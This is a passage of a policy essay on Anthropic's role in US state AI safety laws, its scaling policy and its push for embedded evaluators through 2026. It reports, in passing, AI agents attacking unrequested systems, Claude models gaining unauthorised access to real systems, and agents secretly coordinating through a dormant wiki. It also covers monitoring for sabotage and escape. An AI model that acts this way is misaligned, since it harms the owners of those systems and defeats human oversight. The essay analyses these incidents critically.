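The basic duties include publishing a short report with each new model, on matters such as its intended uses and supported languages, and reporting serious safety incidents to the state. Only large developers have to publish a safety plan and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and only they face the statute's civil penalties. The second lab, which Anthropic designed its spending test to cover, could therefore build one of the world's most capable models without publishing a safety plan. If it used fewer than 10^26 operations, it would not have even the basic duties.

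### Three state laws

SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's proposal, but the company was only one of its sources. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener credited the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

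Amodei says in his X post that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill, and that the bill's authors had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. Reporting from the time partly supports him. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. An earlier version, summarised by the bill tracker LegiPlex, required annual independent audits, which the final law does not require. If Amodei is right, the law could only be as strong as a reluctant rival would tolerate, which is the opposite of a race to the top.

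When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, it again warned that competition could erode voluntary disclosure. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill covered models that passed the same computing threshold as California's law and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators on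 amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the state House had passed by 110 votes to 0. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed it, according to the Daily Herald. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in what he calls the strongest such law in the country. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which now share California's thresholds. They differ mainly on these points:

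| | July 2025 proposal | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | No such duty | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | Not stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
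| **In force** | – | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties from 2028 |

All three laws require a company to report within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. For other incidents, California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Anthropic had requested 15 days in 2024, when SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, and said that so short a deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

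SB 53 is stricter than the July 2025 proposal in some ways. Under the proposal, a lab that broke its own plan and said so would not have lied, although it could no longer honestly certify compliance. Under SB 53, failing to follow the plan is itself a violation. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

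The penalties are small, however. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller.

The incident reports also do little to encourage a race to the top, because California exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish only an annual summary that names no companies. Officials may learn a great deal from the reports, but customers and job candidates cannot use them to judge which companies are careful.

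### What Anthropic published to comply

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework, much of which came from the RSP. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. It also sets out capability tiers for each kind of risk and explains how Anthropic protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

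Anthropic kept the new framework, which is its plan for complying with the law, separate from the RSP, a voluntary policy that may go further. The pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped two months later, had been part of the RSP. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken even a legally enforced plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic accurately said the law ensured that companies could not abandon their practices "quietly", but they can still abandon many of them publicly.

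### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X to Clark's essay about technological optimism and fear. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, for example by supporting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow.

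Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and said that Anthropic had supported the exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. In his 2026 post, he recalls reading economic theory on regulatory capture during the SB 1047 debate to see whether the charge had merit. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries, but that critics were applying the idea to AI in a way that made almost no sense.

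The text of SB 53 mostly supports him. The law places no duties on a small company that hasn't trained a model above the computing threshold, and only the basic duties on one that has. Sacks could have made a stronger argument by citing Anthropic's July proposal, which suggested applying the full rules to companies with as little as a fifth of the revenue that SB 53 specifies.

A narrower form of the charge is harder to answer, because rules based on what Anthropic already does place little burden on Anthropic and more on large rivals that have done less. But the race to the top is meant to put this kind of pressure on rivals, as Amodei has openly said. Whether the public should object depends on whether the practices make AI safer, and the safety advocates who criticise these laws doubt that they do enough.

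### Weak plans and narrow protections

Safety advocates complain that disclosure laws set no standard of safety. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's plan must address, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does next, but lets the developer choose its own policy on each. A company that promises ten demanding tests and runs only nine has broken its plan and risks a fine, while a company that promises only that a committee will discuss any dangerous model before release complies by holding the meeting. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both to promise less. That would be a sensible reason for Anthropic to keep its more ambitious policy voluntary, although the company said it did so to go beyond what the law requires.

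The Illinois audits only partly solve the problem. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. An outsider will therefore check claims that the public now has to take on trust. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", so a company whose standards require only that a committee meet would pass an honest audit if the committee met.

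Whistleblowers could reveal that a safety plan is weaker in practice than on paper, but SB 53 gives its new protections only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Other employees keep their general right under California law to report violations, including violations of SB 53. But if a company endangers the public without breaking any law, the new protections cover a safety researcher who reports the danger to the attorney general and not an engineer on another team who does the same. Many dangers could fall into this category because there are so few rules about what a safety plan must contain.

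Amodei denies that Anthropic settled for a weak law. According to the translation in 凤凰网, he says the company made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning, and that its passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. There is some outside evidence for the Massachusetts claim. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over a proposal there to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Those evaluators would assess the catastrophic risks of the models themselves, which the Illinois auditors do not have to do.

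## Why Amodei came to say that disclosure was not enough: 2026

Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise in version 3 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The promise was to pause when safeguards were not ready, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces it back to the policy's first version.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. He also thought Anthropic would help nobody if it stopped training models. In remarks quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a shift in policy toward competitiveness and growth, and said discussion of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level.

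Kaplan's reasoning raises a problem for the race-to-the-top argument. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that other labs would adopt the same kind of rule. If enough of them had promised to stop in the same circumstances, Anthropic would not have had to pause alone.

Anthropic replaced the pause with more disclosure. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, periodic reports in which the company makes its case for how large the risks from its models are, and outside review of those reports. The policy also separates what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it thinks one company can do alone. PC Gamer quotes the company telling critics that the revision "commits us to more transparency about our plans". In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve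 the reviewers.

Critics thought Anthropic had replaced a rule with a request for trust. An outsider could in principle have caught Anthropic breaking the old promise, because a model either had the required safeguards or did not. Now Anthropic has to argue that the risk is acceptable, and it can change the terms. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

The reports contained more than some sceptics expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had doubted their value. After the 186-page August report, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

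### From publishing to permission

By June, Amodei thought publication was not enough, even if the law required it of everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called transparency the right approach "at that time". He repeated his objection from the SB 1047 debate that detailed rules written too early would probably miss the largest risks. As an example, he said that RSP requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. Disclosure was meant to provide the evidence for more precise laws later.

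He now considered the evidence sufficient. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how frontier AI could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

The disclosure laws could not have contributed much to this change of mind, because California's had been in force for only about five months and New York's had not yet taken effect. Amodei also gave a second reason for having stopped at transparency, saying that such measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". The first reason implies that the 2025 policy was correct for its time, while the second implies that it was a compromise with politicians who would accept nothing stronger.

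Amodei wanted the United States to regulate AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a threshold of computing power to outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests or license private organisations to do so. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release. He wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism.

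Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. The proposal called for risk reports every six months, incident reports within 15 days, and a safeguard against developers choosing lenient evaluators. Without that safeguard, developers would have a reason to choose lenient evaluators, which would encourage evaluators who wanted their business to be lenient.

### Who chooses what to leave out

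Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), turned to what happens inside companies before a release. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

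Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who have ongoing, employee-like access to a company. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Even an honest company has to decide which findings matter, and outsiders cannot judge that decision without seeing what it left out.

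Embedded evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, and publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Ball welcomed the idea but objected that most of what Anthropic learned during a slowdown would stay within the company or among researchers. People deciding whether to rely on Claude read its documentation, which another expert report would not improve.

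On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio as an evaluator. METR sent six people. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access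 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### What METR concluded

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since earlier in the year, with less access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that it accepted the February report's conclusion that automated AI research posed a very low risk of catastrophe, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected that conclusion.

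For the August report, METR first reviewed the section on misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

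Anthropic gave a second team much more access, sharing internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models and letting it interview staff. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the team agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the stronger view of METR researcher Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

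According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of slowing down. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to withhold. Readers now rely on METR instead of Anthropic for the conclusion, but Anthropic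 still decides how much of METR's evidence they see.

Some people doubt that METR can be relied on this much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside. The November review is some evidence of independence, because it shows that METR will contradict Anthropic on an important point. It does not resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss METR, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

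### The November principles

Amodei's answer is to make such access compulsory. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
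2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much stronger model to build its successors.
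5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The table compares these principles with his earlier positions.

| | July 2025 framework | June 2026 essay | November 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory outside tests** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **What the government could block** | Nothing | Releases | Releases, internal use and frontier training |
| **Mandatory embedded evaluators** | No | No | Yes |
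| **Limits on the speed of progress** | No | No | Yes |

According to Stanton, Amodei argues for compulsion because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public however careful the others were. He said much the same about voluntary plans in 2024, but in 2025 he asked only for a law that left companies to write their own plans.

Anthropic took some of the steps on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that the company plans to move more than 100 engineers to its safety team. Anthropic loses time against its competitors by postponing the training.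 The 14-day wait is short, and its value depends on what the company does if it finds a problem near the end of it.

Congress may not act. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Candour when the news was bad

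Lawmakers who rely on Anthropic's advice need to know how candid it is about its own failures. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Amodei later said such incidents at Anthropic were similar to OpenAI's but less severe. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, and not every developer has done the same. Ball recounts that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, revealed that autonomous agents had been using a dormant German wiki to coordinate.

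Anthropic was less reliable about the cause. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from that account. The cause matters to a legislator because a company can fix a badly set up test, but the public may need protection from a model that will attack real systems when it gets the chance.

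The letter was one of nine complaints that Nathan Calvin made in October. Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, was responding to a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list. By Calvin's account, the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, with language that seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI. It also appeared to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways than a rival bill, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than no law, given how much state law it would displace.

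Amodei said he had not read the draft. That may mean he did not deliberately contradict his June essay, in which he had asked for a power to block releases, but it also means Anthropic gave Congress legislative text that he had not checked against his published position.

Four of Calvin's other complaints were about speed: an in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on automated AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Two were about the weaker RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which he said had no binding provisions on internal use of models. The last was about Anthropic's remark, after the industry signed an accord at the White House, that "you can't do safety from second place".

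Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. They included supporting SB 53 and export controls, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, clashing with the Department of War, publishing the June essay and long safety reports, and giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while it built stronger cyber safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that this delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

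The ninth decision, to apply very strict biological safeguards, is evidence against Amodei's theory. He said that rivals sometimes use those safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic. In that part of the market, Anthropic's visible caution loses it customers to less strict competitors.

He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's sacrifices were costly, though he thought circumstances had forced several of them. Amodei's list shows that the company will give up money for safety, and Calvin's shows that it is still speeding up the technology and that its lobbying does not always match its essays.

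Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, has criticised how candid the leaders are in public. Anthropic promised in 2023 to sound the alarm if the evidence turned pessimistic, but its leaders have expressed strong optimism about controlling AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticises them and finds no clear account of how they would decide to halt. In Part 2, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not describe what would persuade it.

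### Did rivals follow?

On 12 September, Amodei published his call for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that day to give outsiders the same employee-level access. This is the best evidence yet for the race to the top. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and the timing strongly supports that reading.

OpenAI delivered something narrower when it announced agreements on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.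 Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI did not mention the pledge. As with the safety frameworks of 2023, either a government request or Anthropic's example could therefore explain the programme.

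OpenAI also had its own reason to let outsiders in, because its agents had been involved in the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain work from this conclusion, but the argument holds regardless of Anthropic's example. Meanwhile, employees of AI labs had called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's September essay links to. Anthropic probably influenced when Altman made his pledge and what he promised, but the incident, the letter and the accord would have pushed OpenAI toward some kind of outside scrutiny anyway.

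The two companies took similar steps again on 30 November. A few hours after Part 2 appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and said OpenAI had delayed its next flagship model too. OpenAI probably decided on the delay before it saw Amodei's essay, since a company is unlikely to make such a decision within hours.

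OpenAI also released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about 4, and lower is better. Developers can track perplexity during training, so outsiders can use the data to judge progress without relying on product launches. Earlier that month, Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's pace, so OpenAI may have been setting the example on this kind of disclosure.

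Amodei's wider plan depends on rivals cooperating as well as imitating each other. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which, as Ball notes, would require a narrow exemption from US antitrust law. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, has argued that rivalry over safety can hinder cooperation. A company that attracts recruits by being the safest benefits when its competitors look careless, and loses that advantage when everyone adopts a common standard. Anthropic's remark about second place points to a further difficulty. If every company believes it must lead to be safe, none will accept a pace that leaves it behind.
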